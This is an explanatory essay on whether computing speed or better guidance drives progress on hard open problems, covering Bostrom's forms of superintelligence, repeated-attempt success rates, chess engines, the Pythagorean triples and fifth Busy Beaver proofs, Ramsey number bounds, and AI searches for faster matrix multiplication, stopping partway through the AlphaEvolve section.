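# Does intelligence or computing speed limit progress on hard open problems?

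## What speed and intelligence mean for an unsolved problem

An open problem in mathematics or science is a precisely stated question to which nobody has published a correct answer. It can stay open because nobody has searched long enough, had the right idea, or gathered the necessary data or run the necessary experiment. A faster computer helps when the problem needs a longer search. Whether it helps when an idea is missing is less clear, and depends on what "speed" and "intelligence" mean.

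Speed is the number of steps of thought or calculation that a solver completes in a given time, with the quality of each step unchanged. Intelligence, in the narrow sense used here, is the ability to solve a problem in fewer steps by choosing better what to try. Both affect a search, which is the process of generating and testing candidate solutions or candidate steps of a proof. Guidance is anything that helps determine which candidates to try first or skip, such as a theorem, a heuristic (a rule of thumb that usually works), or a model trained on earlier examples. A verifier is a procedure that automatically checks whether a proposed solution is correct. For someone trying to open a combination lock, trying different combinations is the search, pulling the shackle is the verifier, quick fingers provide speed, and knowing the owner's birthday provides guidance.

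### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) distinguished speed from intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, where he called a mind that merely thinks fast "weakly" superhuman. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. He added that the result might be different if someone rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

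The best-known version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms of intellect far beyond the human one. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains, according to the definition that EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* entry takes from the book. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, adds Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach. The three forms differ in direct reach because each suits different tasks, but they have the same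 indirect reach because any of them could eventually produce the others. For example, a fast mind of ordinary ability could use its extra years to build a cleverer one.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, accuses Bostrom of shifting between three meanings of intelligence: the ability to do most of what human minds can do, a single measurable quantity of general mental power, and skill at prediction and planning. An argument that holds under one meaning can fail under another. Counting the steps a solver needs is cruder than any of these, but it applies to one problem at a time and does not assume that a solver good at one problem will be good at the next.

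A well-known objection holds that the three forms of superintelligence are really one, because higher quality amounts to much greater speed. A Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, can compute anything that any known computer can, and it works by applying one small rule after another. A person with pencil, paper and unlimited time can do the same by hand. On this view, a patient clerk could eventually work out whatever a quality superintelligence can.

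No single multiple of speed can stand in for a better method, because the multiple depends on the problem. A solver that runs 10 percent faster finishes every task in about 9 percent less time. A better method hardly changes some tasks but turns others from impractical to easy. For example, sorting a million records by comparing each with every other takes about a million million comparisons. If the number of comparisons grows as n log n instead of n², the same machine needs about 20 million, which is 50,000 times fewer. For ten records, the saving is only about threefold.

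The clerk also has to know which rules to follow. A monkey could solve nothing with the fastest computer, and a person with the same computer would still have to think of a procedure. The objection still has some force, because an outsider often cannot tell greater speed from greater intelligence. A program that searches through designs ten times faster may seem more intelligent, and a laboratory that cannot improve a measurement can often repeat it until the errors average out.

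### Twenty steps with ten choices each

Suppose a solution has 20 steps, with 10 choices at each step, and only one sequence of choices works. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A machine that tests a billion sequences a second needs 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years, to test them all. A machine 1,000 times faster needs a little over three years. But each additional step multiplies the number of sequences by ten, so the faster machine would need 3,200 years for a 23-step problem. A thousandfold gain in speed therefore adds only three steps to what a machine can search in a given time, however many steps it could search before.

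If the slower machine has guidance that rules out half of the choices at each step, five choices remain at each of the 20 steps. That leaves 5²⁰ paths, about 9.5 × 10¹³, which the machine can test in roughly 26 hours. The guidance cuts the number of paths by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

| Steps in the solution | Time with 10 choices a step | Time with 5 choices a step | Speed-up that would have done the same |
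|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 0.01 seconds | about 1,000 times |
| 20 | 3,200 years | 26 hours | about 1 million times |
| 30 | 32 trillion years | 29,500 years | about 1 billion times |

For a 10-step solution, this guidance helps about as much as the faster machine. For a 30-step solution, it helps as much as a billionfold gain in speed, but the search is still infeasible. When solutions are long, better guidance extends the range of feasible problems much further than speed does, though it does not make every problem feasible.

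The table leaves out the time guidance takes to compute and the chance that it is wrong. At 20 steps, the guided machine could spend a million times longer on each path and still finish as soon as the unguided one. But if the guidance keeps the correct choice 95 percent of the time at each step, the correct path survives all 20 steps with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. In the other 64 percent of cases, the machine would search its whole shortened list and miss a solution that an exhaustive search would find.

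Chess engines show the same arithmetic. ChessBase's *The future is here*, a 2017 news report, estimated that running Stockfish, a leading chess program, 900 times slower would reduce its search depth by roughly 8 moves. If a move here means one player's turn, each further turn multiplied Stockfish's work by about 2.3, the eighth root of 900. A typical position offers thirty or more legal moves, so even a program famous for its speed was skipping nearly all possible lines of play.

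### Repeated attempts, and the case where they never succeed

Many AI systems do not work through a tree in order. They produce a complete attempt with some randomness in it, check it, and produce another. Let q be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − q, and K independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ᴷ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)ᴷ

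If q is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63 percent after 1,000 attempts and 99 percent after 5,000. If q is one in a million, the chance is about 1 percent after 10,000 attempts. When q × K is small, this chance is roughly q × K, so doubling the number of attempts helps about as much as doubling q. If q is zero, the chance is zero no matter how many attempts a machine makes.

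Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested this by letting language models try each problem up to 10,000 times. On CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02 percent of them with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000, an increase of more than 300 times. The eight models of the older Pythia family solved none, even with 10,000 attempts, and the researchers suspected that these models had seen too little computer code in training. All of these models are weak by the standards of 2026, but that does not change the finding that extra attempts helped only Gemma-2B.

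A language model that gives every possible text some positive probability never has a q of exactly zero, and Brown and colleagues point out that such a model would solve everything with unlimited attempts. In practice, though, a q of 10⁻³⁰ is the same as zero. A run of failures cannot show how small q is. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) reanalyzed the published data from the 2024 experiment and found that a much larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had no success in 10,000 attempts on 87 of 140 CodeContests tasks. For any one of those tasks, this result is consistent with any q from zero to 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If q were 3 in 10,000, another 10,000 attempts would probably include a success.

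They also proved that if evaluators make n attempts at each task and record only the number of successes, those counts determine the success rate for up to n attempts but, in general, not for any larger number. This holds even with an unlimited supply of tasks. In four test cases with 16 attempts per task, the same counts were consistent with failure rates at 1,000 attempts that differed by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 2,600 in the worst. A handful of failed runs is therefore not enough to show that a system would have solved a problem with more computing, or that it never would have.

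The formula assumes that attempts do not influence one another. But an agent (a running copy of an AI model that can take actions such as running code or sending messages) may read its own failed attempts and change its approach. Extra time can then change q as well as add attempts.

### Recognising a correct answer

More attempts help little if nobody can tell which one succeeded. On school-competition mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a correct final answer at least once for 82.9 percent of problems with 100 attempts and for 98.44 percent with 10,000. They then tried to choose one answer per problem without knowing the solution, either by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers. Over the same range, the best improvement was only from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. Formal proofs and programming tasks with test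 cases did not have this problem because software could check every attempt.

For proofs the usual verifier is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small core program confirms that each step follows from the stated definitions, the accepted axioms and results already proved. The program rejects a proof with a gap, regardless of who wrote it, and accepts a valid one however strange it looks. People still have to judge whether the formal statement says what the original question asked, and mistakes there can be hard to see. For example, if no object can satisfy a theorem's conditions, Lean will accept a correct proof of it even though the theorem applies to nothing. People also have to check that the author has not added the missing part as an extra axiom, and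 decide whether the result is new and whether it matters. Brown and colleagues could use Lean to check their models' work on 130 problems because other people had already translated those problems into Lean.

### Work that divides and work that has to wait

Testing 10²⁰ paths is easy to divide among machines. A thousand ordinary machines, each testing its own share, finish as soon as one machine a thousand times as fast. Independent attempts can be divided just as well. For work like this, Bostrom's collective form can fully substitute for his speed form, and a laboratory can get the effect of speed by renting more computers.

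If step 12 of a calculation needs the result of step 11, a second machine cannot start step 12 early. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call problems made of such steps inherently serial. They include mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making in this category, and argue that AI designs built around parallel work face fundamental limits on these problems. Checking a proof is easier to divide among machines than finding one. Each line of a finished proof lists what it depends on, so many machines can check different lines at the same time, but the person or program searching for the proof often could not guess the next line before settling the previous one.

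Most real work combines parts that can run in parallel with parts that have to run in sequence. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a fraction s of the work has to run in sequence, N machines need s + (1 − s)/N of the original time. If s is 5 percent, a thousand machines finish a little under 20 times sooner, and a million machines cannot do better than 20 times. A single machine a thousand times as fast would finish a thousand times sooner.

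*Superintelligence 5* concludes that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can do, since a group has to split the task and spend effort on communication. Someone looking for a fact online at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, whereas ten people looking separately find it only a bit sooner than one. The one exception the guide gives is that the members of a group may know different things. That exception could be decisive for an open problem, because a thousand copies of one model all have the same q. If that q is zero, they all fail, while a single solver with a different education might have a q above zero.

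Human science offers some evidence about the effect of adding solvers, but it is hard to interpret. A commenter under the guide reports that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, so the total number of advances hardly depended on the number of scientists. He blames the way science spreads and rewards results. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries. Either explanation could account for the decline, and the commenter had not published his data.

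### What more computation buys

"More computation" can mean more training compute or more inference compute. Training compute is the computation developers use to make a model, before it is applied to the problem. Inference compute is what the finished model uses while working on the problem. In the formula, inference compute mostly raises K by allowing more search, while training compute raises q by providing better guidance. Inference compute can also raise q when a model reasons at length within a single attempt.

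Whether it is better to buy more attempts or a larger model depends on the problem. Brown and colleagues gave a small and a large Llama-3 model the same budget of inference compute, which let the small one make more attempts. The small model solved more problems on two sets of school mathematics and on the formal proofs, but the large model almost always solved more on CodeContests. A cheaper model given several attempts can also solve more for less money than an expensive model given one. With 2024 models and prices, five attempts with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.62 percent of a set of software repair tasks for $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24 percent for $39.

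Chess gives the cleanest view of the exchange between speed and guidance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined up to about 200 million positions a second by the usual estimate. The version of Stockfish that won the main computer championship in 2016 examined about 60 million, scoring each with features that strong players and programmers had designed by hand. AlphaZero, a program from the Google company DeepMind, examined about 60,000. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reported in December 2018 that AlphaZero won 155 games of a 1,000-game match against that Stockfish and lost 6, with the rest drawn. (Their preliminary paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, has slightly different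 speeds, 80,000 against 70 million, and both pairs of figures still circulate.)

A neural network guided AlphaZero's search. For any position, it assigned a probability to each legal move and estimated how the game would end. The search simulated lines of play, preferring moves that the network rated highly and that it had not yet visited often, then chose a move from the visit counts. Training began with random play and only the rules of the game. After each game, the training procedure adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual outcome and its move probabilities closer to the search results. The adjusted network then improved later searches. Training for chess took about nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games. Match play used four such chips. The self-play used about as much chip time as 3,500 match games.

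Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, so it examined about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's, and it still won. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, a Chess.com news report, Stockfish began to outscore AlphaZero when it had 30 times as much thinking time. The balance therefore tipped somewhere between 10,000 and 30,000 Stockfish positions for each one of AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's better guidance made up for examining far fewer positions, but only up to that point.

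Positions per second measures steps, but it is a poor measure of total computation, because each of AlphaZero's positions required a pass through a large neural network, which takes far more arithmetic than Stockfish's scoring formula. *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's public account of the match (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), explains that each program ran on the hardware it was designed for. Stockfish used 44 ordinary processor cores, and AlphaZero used the four special chips and 44 cores as well. The match therefore shows that AlphaZero needed far fewer steps, not that it computed less. Stockfish's guidance also took years of work by the people who tuned it.

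Stockfish's developers later combined the two approaches. Newer versions still search a tree at high speed but score positions with a small neural network called NNUE. *Learning Chess With Language Models and Transformers* (2022) describes these versions as stronger than the classical ones.

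## Problems settled by checking every case

Some mathematical questions involve a finite number of cases, so a computer could in principle answer them by trying each one. There are usually far too many cases to list, and settling such questions has required finding ways to rule out huge numbers of cases at once. This is true even though these are the open problems that computing speed alone is most likely to solve.

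### Colouring the numbers up to 7,825

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as with 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. The best colouring known in 2015 covered the numbers up to 7,664. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

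A computer can check a proposed colouring of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. The other half of the result is harder because it concerns all 2⁷⁸²⁵ (about 3.6 × 10²³⁵⁵) colourings of the first 7,825 numbers.

Heule and colleagues first translated the question into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which consists of variables that can be true or false and conditions on them, called clauses. The task is to find values that meet every condition or to show that there are none. In their version, each number had one variable, true for red and false for blue, and each triple had two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause requires at least one red number and the other at least one blue number. There were 9,472 triples involving 6,494 numbers. The remaining numbers belong to no triple and can have either colour.

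Heule and colleagues then simplified the problem in two ways. First, their program dropped every triple containing a number that belongs to no other triple, since that number can always take a colour that keeps the triple from being all one colour. Dropping a triple may leave other numbers with only one triple, so the program repeated the step until nothing changed, leaving 3,745 numbers and 7,336 triples. Second, they fixed the colour of 2,520, the number that appears in the most triples. Swapping red and blue throughout turns any valid colouring into another valid one, so only half of the colourings need checking. About 10¹¹²⁷ colourings were left.

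They then used cube-and-conquer, a method that combines two kinds of SAT solver (a program for satisfiability problems). The first solver picks a number and splits the problem into two subproblems, one in which that number is red and one in which it is blue, then splits each of these in the same way. A cube is the list of colour choices that lead to one subproblem.

The choice of number matters because colouring some numbers restricts many others. If 3 and 4 are both red, 5 has to be blue, and that may force the colours of further numbers. If only 3 is red, 4 and 5 can no longer both be red, which is a tighter constraint than the original. Before each division, the solver tried candidate numbers in both colours, followed the forced consequences, and added up the new two-number constraints, giving more weight to those that seemed likely to force a colour later. It then divided on the number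 with the best combined score for the two colours.

Heule and colleagues stopped dividing a branch when it contained about 3,000 two-number constraints. This produced a million subproblems, each with 12 to 49 colours already chosen, in about 1,000 seconds on one processor core. Dividing every branch exactly 20 times would also give about a million subproblems, but that works badly on hard problems.

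The solver then divided each of these again, producing billions of pieces in total, and a second solver, Glucose, worked through them. Whenever Glucose reached a contradiction, it used a technique called clause learning. It identified a combination of choices that caused the contradiction and added a clause ruling out that combination, and it could reuse the clause on later pieces of the same subproblem. Division took 21,900 core-hours and Glucose took 13,200, so more than 60 percent of the computation went into deciding where to divide. With 800 cores in parallel, the whole job took about two days.

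The proof was too long for a person to check, so Glucose recorded its deductions in a format that a separate program can verify. The record took up almost 200 terabytes, and verifying it took about 16,000 core-hours. A further check confirmed that the million subproblems together covered every colouring. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 core-hours.

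The computation also showed why no valid colouring can include 7,825. Once the colour of 2,520 is fixed, each of 2,304 numbers has the same colour in every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour, and 625 and 7,800 share the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so either colour for 7,825 completes a triple of a single colour. Heule and colleagues left open whether a human-readable proof exists.

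### How much the hardware contributed

A core that tested a billion colourings a second would get through about 10¹⁷ in 35,000 hours. About 10¹¹²⁷ remained after the simplifications, far more than any conceivable hardware could test one by one, so nearly all of them were ruled out by deductions that each eliminated a vast family of colourings.

The rule for choosing where to divide had a more modest effect. With the solver's default rule, Heule and colleagues estimated that the job would take 300,000 core-hours. Adjusting the rule by hand to suit this problem cut the total to about 35,000. Converted into waiting time, and assuming that the work divides evenly, the figures are:

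| Rule for dividing the problem | One core | 800 cores |
|---|---|---|
| Default (estimated) | 34 years | 16 days |
| Adjusted by hand | 4 years | 2 days |

The adjusted rule sped up the search about ninefold, and the cluster sped it up 800-fold. The first figure is uncertain because nobody ran the default rule to completion. On five randomly chosen subproblems, the adjusted rule was only 1.2 to 3.4 times as fast as the default, though Heule and colleagues ran those tests with a feature that helps the adjusted rule switched off. On one of the five, Glucose alone took 156 seconds and the combined method took 143.

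### The fifth Busy Beaver number

Some finite problems include cases that running a computer longer cannot settle. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced a game about Turing machines, the simple abstract computers described earlier. Each machine starts on an endless tape of zeros and follows a small table of rules. Each rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Some machines halt and others run forever. The fifth Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with five states and two symbols can take.

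In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this was the record required showing that every other five-state machine either halts no later or never halts. An online collaboration completed the proof in 2024, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

There are about 16.7 trillion possible rule tables. The proof avoids most of them by starting with an empty table and filling in a rule only when the machine needs it. This way it never considers tables that differ only in rules the machine does not reach, or only in the names of the states. That leaves 181,385,789 machines, a reduction of about 92,000 times. The proof then applies a series of methods to them:

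| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Detecting a loop, or a halt during the same short run | 175,373,810 |
| Two automatic methods for finding a closed set | 6,011,719 |
| Checking a closed set found in advance | 40 |
| Running the machine until it halts | 183 |
| Reducing it to a machine already settled | 24 |
| Writing a proof for that machine alone | 13 |

A closed set is a collection of situations (tape contents, position and state) that includes the starting situation and contains no halting situation, and in which every step leads to another situation in the set. A machine that has such a set can therefore never halt. The set may include many situations that the machine never reaches, which often makes it much simpler to describe than the machine's actual history.

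People had to work out what each of the 13 remaining machines was doing. One of them, Skelet #1, starts repeating itself only after about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps. A computer simulating a billion steps a second would need more than 10³⁵ years to reach that point. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki found the repetition by analyzing the machine in detail and using a program that skips long predictable stretches.

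Another machine, Skelet #17, was the last to be solved. Its tape encodes a growing list of numbers, and it would halt only if the first two became zero while all the others were even. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) proves that this never happens, so the machine never halts. A contributor known as mxdys then wrote a different proof in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean, and completed the whole result.

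Georgi Georgiev, a programmer who uses the name Skelet, had singled out all 13 machines in 2003. They were either among the 43 that his program could not settle or among those he had marked as easy to prove by hand. Computers became much faster over the next two decades, but completing the proof still required new arguments. The finished proof originally took 13 hours to check on an ordinary laptop, and now takes about 45 minutes on 13 cores. Finding some of the closed sets took several weeks of computation, much less than the Pythagorean triples calculation.

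The main change before the problem was solved was that the group working on it grew and became better organised. Tristan Stérin started the Busy Beaver Challenge website in 2022, and hundreds of people joined the discussions, most of whom had no university position. They shared their methods, reproduced one another's results and could see how many machines remained. This is closer to Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence than to his speed form, since the contributors brought different ideas to the problem.

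Checking every case may not settle the six-state problem. Blanchard and colleagues report about 33 billion machines, of which about 1,214 remained unsettled in 2025. One of these, Antihydra, starts from the number 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number x with 3x/2 and an odd one with (3x − 1)/2. It halts if the odd numbers ever become more than twice as numerous as the even ones. If the sequence behaves randomly, the chance that this ever happens is about 1 in 10²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁴. Nobody has proved that it never happens, and a faster computer can only confirm that it hasn't happened over more steps. Numerical checks of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, have the same limitation.

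### Old programs on new computers

We can't cleanly separate the effects of hardware and algorithms in these two cases, because nobody has tried to solve them with decades-old software on a modern machine. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran this kind of experiment on 200 SAT problems. They tested three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer, giving each solver 15 minutes per problem.

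| Problems solved out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, on average | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, on average | 94 | 191 |
| At least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| At least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

On average, the old solvers solved 27 more problems on the new computer, while switching to the new solvers on the old computer added 41. Making both changes added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The new solvers on the old computer tied with the old solvers on the new one in the number of problems that at least one solver in the group could solve. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, though there was no clear winner.

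The experiment has biases in both directions. It used only single-core solvers, so the 2019 computer could not use its other cores to speed up a solution. The problems came from a set that researchers had often used to tune their solvers, which probably helped the newer ones. On the other hand, designers had adapted the new solvers to modern machines. MapleSat19, the winner of a 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, fewer than the best old solver solved on the new computer.

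The oldest methods gained least from the new hardware. Satz, a 1998 solver without clause learning, solved 7 problems on the old computer and 9 on the new one. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had written comparable versions of several historical methods. His basic search program solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, while his program with clause learning went from 31 to 98. We would expect this from the search-tree example, since a faster machine extends an unguided search by only a few steps. Guidance can also come from simplifying the problems beforehand. When a second program did this, the basic search solved 45 problems on the new computer instead of 4.

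Algorithms for other problems have improved much more or much less than those for SAT. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 algorithm families, each consisting of the known algorithms for one problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, usually because someone found a far less demanding replacement for a method whose running time grew exponentially with the size of the problem.

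Most algorithm families improved more slowly than hardware on small inputs but did better on large ones. The share that improved faster than computer chips was 18 percent for inputs of a thousand items, 30 percent for a million and 43 percent for a billion. At a million items, the median family's algorithms became 15 percent faster each year, and any further speedup came from hardware. Its algorithms would have improved faster than hardware at about a trillion items.

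Sherry and Thompson counted only worst-case improvements in algorithms that give exact answers. Their count would leave out much of the progress of SAT solvers, which now solve many practical problems quickly but still take exponential time in the worst case. Grace's earlier study, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), measured performance directly and found a narrower range, estimating that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware.

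### Why 43 points are still too many

A problem can have far fewer cases than the Pythagorean triples problem and still resist every method tried so far. *Study of Exoo's Lower Bound for Ramsey number $R(5,5)$* (Ge, Jayasooriya and colleagues, 2022) describes one such problem, which is to find the size of the smallest group of people that must include either five who all know one another or five who are all strangers. This size is the Ramsey number R(5,5). With three people instead of five, the answer is 6, and with four it is 18.

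Mathematicians represent the people as points and join every pair with a red line if they know each other and a blue line if they do not. With 43 points there are 903 lines, so there are 2⁹⁰³ colourings, or about 6.8 × 10²⁷¹. The points can be renumbered in about 6 × 10⁵² ways, but even if a program could treat all renumbered versions of a colouring as one, at least 10²¹⁹ colourings would remain.

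That is far fewer than the 10¹¹²⁷ colourings left in the Pythagorean triples problem after its simplifications. The difference in difficulty probably comes partly from how soon one choice forces another. In a Pythagorean triple, once two numbers have the same colour, the third must have the other colour. Five points have ten lines between them, and the last line's colour is forced only after the other nine have the same colour. A solver therefore has to make many more choices before it can deduce anything.

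One suitable colouring is enough to prove a lower bound. In 1989 Geoffrey Exoo showed that R(5,5) is at least 43 by colouring the lines between 42 points with two colours so that no five points were joined entirely in one colour. Proving an upper bound requires ruling out every colouring of a given number of points. *$R(5,5) \le 48$* (Angeltveit and McKay, 2017) lowered the upper bound from 49 to 48, and *$R(5,5)\le 46$* (Angeltveit and McKay, 2024) lowered it to 46.

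Their method uses a smaller Ramsey number, R(4,5)=25. Among the points joined to any one point by red lines, no four can be joined entirely in red, because adding the first point would make five. But any 25 points must contain either four joined entirely in red or five joined entirely in blue. *A Formal Proof of R(4,5)=25* (2024) confirmed this with computer-checked reasoning. So each point has at most 24 red lines and, by the same argument, at most 24 blue ones. With 49 points, every point must have exactly 24 of each. With 46 points, each can have 21 to 24 red lines, and with 43 points, 18 to 24, so the constraint weakens as the bound comes down.

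For the bound of 48, Angeltveit and McKay listed all 352,366 possible arrangements of 24 neighbouring points and tried to fit pairs of them together in about 2 trillion ways. The same approach would have failed for 46, because there are an estimated 5.5 × 10¹⁷ arrangements of 21 neighbouring points alone. Instead, they used an equation that holds for any colouring to show that some points would need neighbourhoods with unusually many lines of one colour, which reduced the list to about 376,000 arrangements. The first computation took about 30 years of processor time, and McKay used about 50 more to repeat it with independent programs.

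Most specialists believe the answer is 43, because extensive searches for a good colouring of 43 points have failed. Researchers know of 656 good colourings of 42 points, and none of them extends to 43. But the searches could have missed a colouring that looks very different from the known ones.

The bounds do not appear to have moved in 2025 or early 2026. In February 2026, *An exact value for the Ramsey number $R(K_5, K_{5-e})$* still cited 46 as the upper bound. A month later, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve raised the lower bounds of five other Ramsey numbers by one each, including R(3,13) from 60 to 61, according to Báo Gia Lai's *AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey*. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite and test search programs.

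In an October 2026 post about a new set of AI-found bounds, theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote that theory does not help with such problems and that almost the only option is to compute. This describes the search for good colourings better than the upper bound on R(5,5), where an equation turned an impossible computation into one that was feasible but still large. Theory has also achieved more for large Ramsey numbers. Morris (2026), in *Some recent results in Ramsey theory*, describes new proofs that improved the general bounds exponentially, but these gains appear as the numbers grow and have not settled R(5,5).

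## Matrix multiplication: automated search against new theory

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Computers multiply matrices to run neural networks and draw three-dimensional graphics, among other things, yet for almost every size nobody knows the smallest number of multiplications needed. There are infinitely many sizes, so no search can cover every size the way the Pythagorean triples computation covered every colouring. A computer can search for a good method at one small size, which people then extend to larger ones. Theorists look for methods that cover all sizes at once. AI systems produced results of both kinds in 2025 and 2026.

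### Seven multiplications instead of eight

Take two 2 × 2 matrices, the first with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the second with rows (e, f) and (g, h). Their product has rows (ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh), which takes eight multiplications to compute directly. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven:

- m₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- m₂ = (c + d)e
- m₃ = a(f − h)
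- m₄ = d(g − e)
- m₅ = (a + b)h
- m₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- m₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top row of the product is m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ and m₃ + m₅. The bottom row is m₂ + m₄ and m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. For example, m₃ + m₅ = (af − ah) + (ah + bh) = af + bh.

Strassen's method uses 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, so it doesn't save work when the entries are single numbers. But the entries can also be matrices. To multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, a program cuts each into four 512 × 512 blocks, applies the formulas to the blocks, and computes each of the seven block products the same way. After ten halvings, it has made 7¹⁰, or 282,475,249, multiplications of single numbers, compared with 8¹⁰, or 1,073,741,824, for the ordinary method.

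Strassen's method multiplies two n × n matrices, where n = 2ᵏ, using 7ᵏ multiplications. Since k = log₂ n, this equals n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807. The number of additions grows no faster, so it doesn't change the power. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power that any method can approach as n grows. Strassen's method shows that ω is at most log₂ 7. It cannot be less than 2, because the result has n² entries.

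The same reasoning works for any block size. If a method multiplies n × n matrices with r multiplications, then ω is at most log r / log n, a rule that *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) traces back to Strassen. Seven multiplications is the minimum for 2 × 2 matrices (*Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication*, 2024), so a lower exponent has to come from larger blocks. The computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams explained in Quanta Magazine that people look for fast methods at small sizes because it is hard to picture the best one for a 100 × 100 matrix (*New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal*, 2024).

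Even for 3 × 3 matrices, the minimum number of multiplications is unknown. The best known method, from 1976, uses 23, and it has been proven that at least 19 are needed. A method would have to use 21 or fewer to beat Strassen's exponent. There are more possible methods for this size than atoms in the universe, according to a DeepMind researcher in Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*.

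### Evolving a program that searches

DeepMind has used two systems, AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve, to search for ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications. In 2022, AlphaTensor, which is based on the game-playing system AlphaZero, treated the choice of multiplications as a game. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's method is applied twice, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

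Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues described AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) and applied it to problems other than matrix multiplication. FunSearch had a language model repeatedly rewrite a short Python function and kept the versions that scored best. Its best-known result was a record-sized solution to the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a certain grid with no three on a line.

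AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies this approach to longer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describe the cycle:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs any version of the program and scores it.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from its database and puts them, with their scores, into a prompt.
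3. A language model proposes changes to the code. DeepMind used two of its Gemini models, a fast one for many suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the new program. Quick tests come first, so that bad versions waste little time.
5. Good versions go into the database, which also preserves some variety so that the search does not settle too early on one approach.

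In a method like Strassen's, each multiplication combines a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix with a weighted sum from the second, and each entry of the result is a weighted sum of these products. A 4 × 4 method with 48 multiplications has 2,304 weights, which must satisfy 4,096 equations. AlphaEvolve evolved better programs to search for the weights, starting from a standard one that adjusts them gradually to reduce the error. If the weights satisfied every equation once rounded to simple values, the method was exact and anyone could check it.

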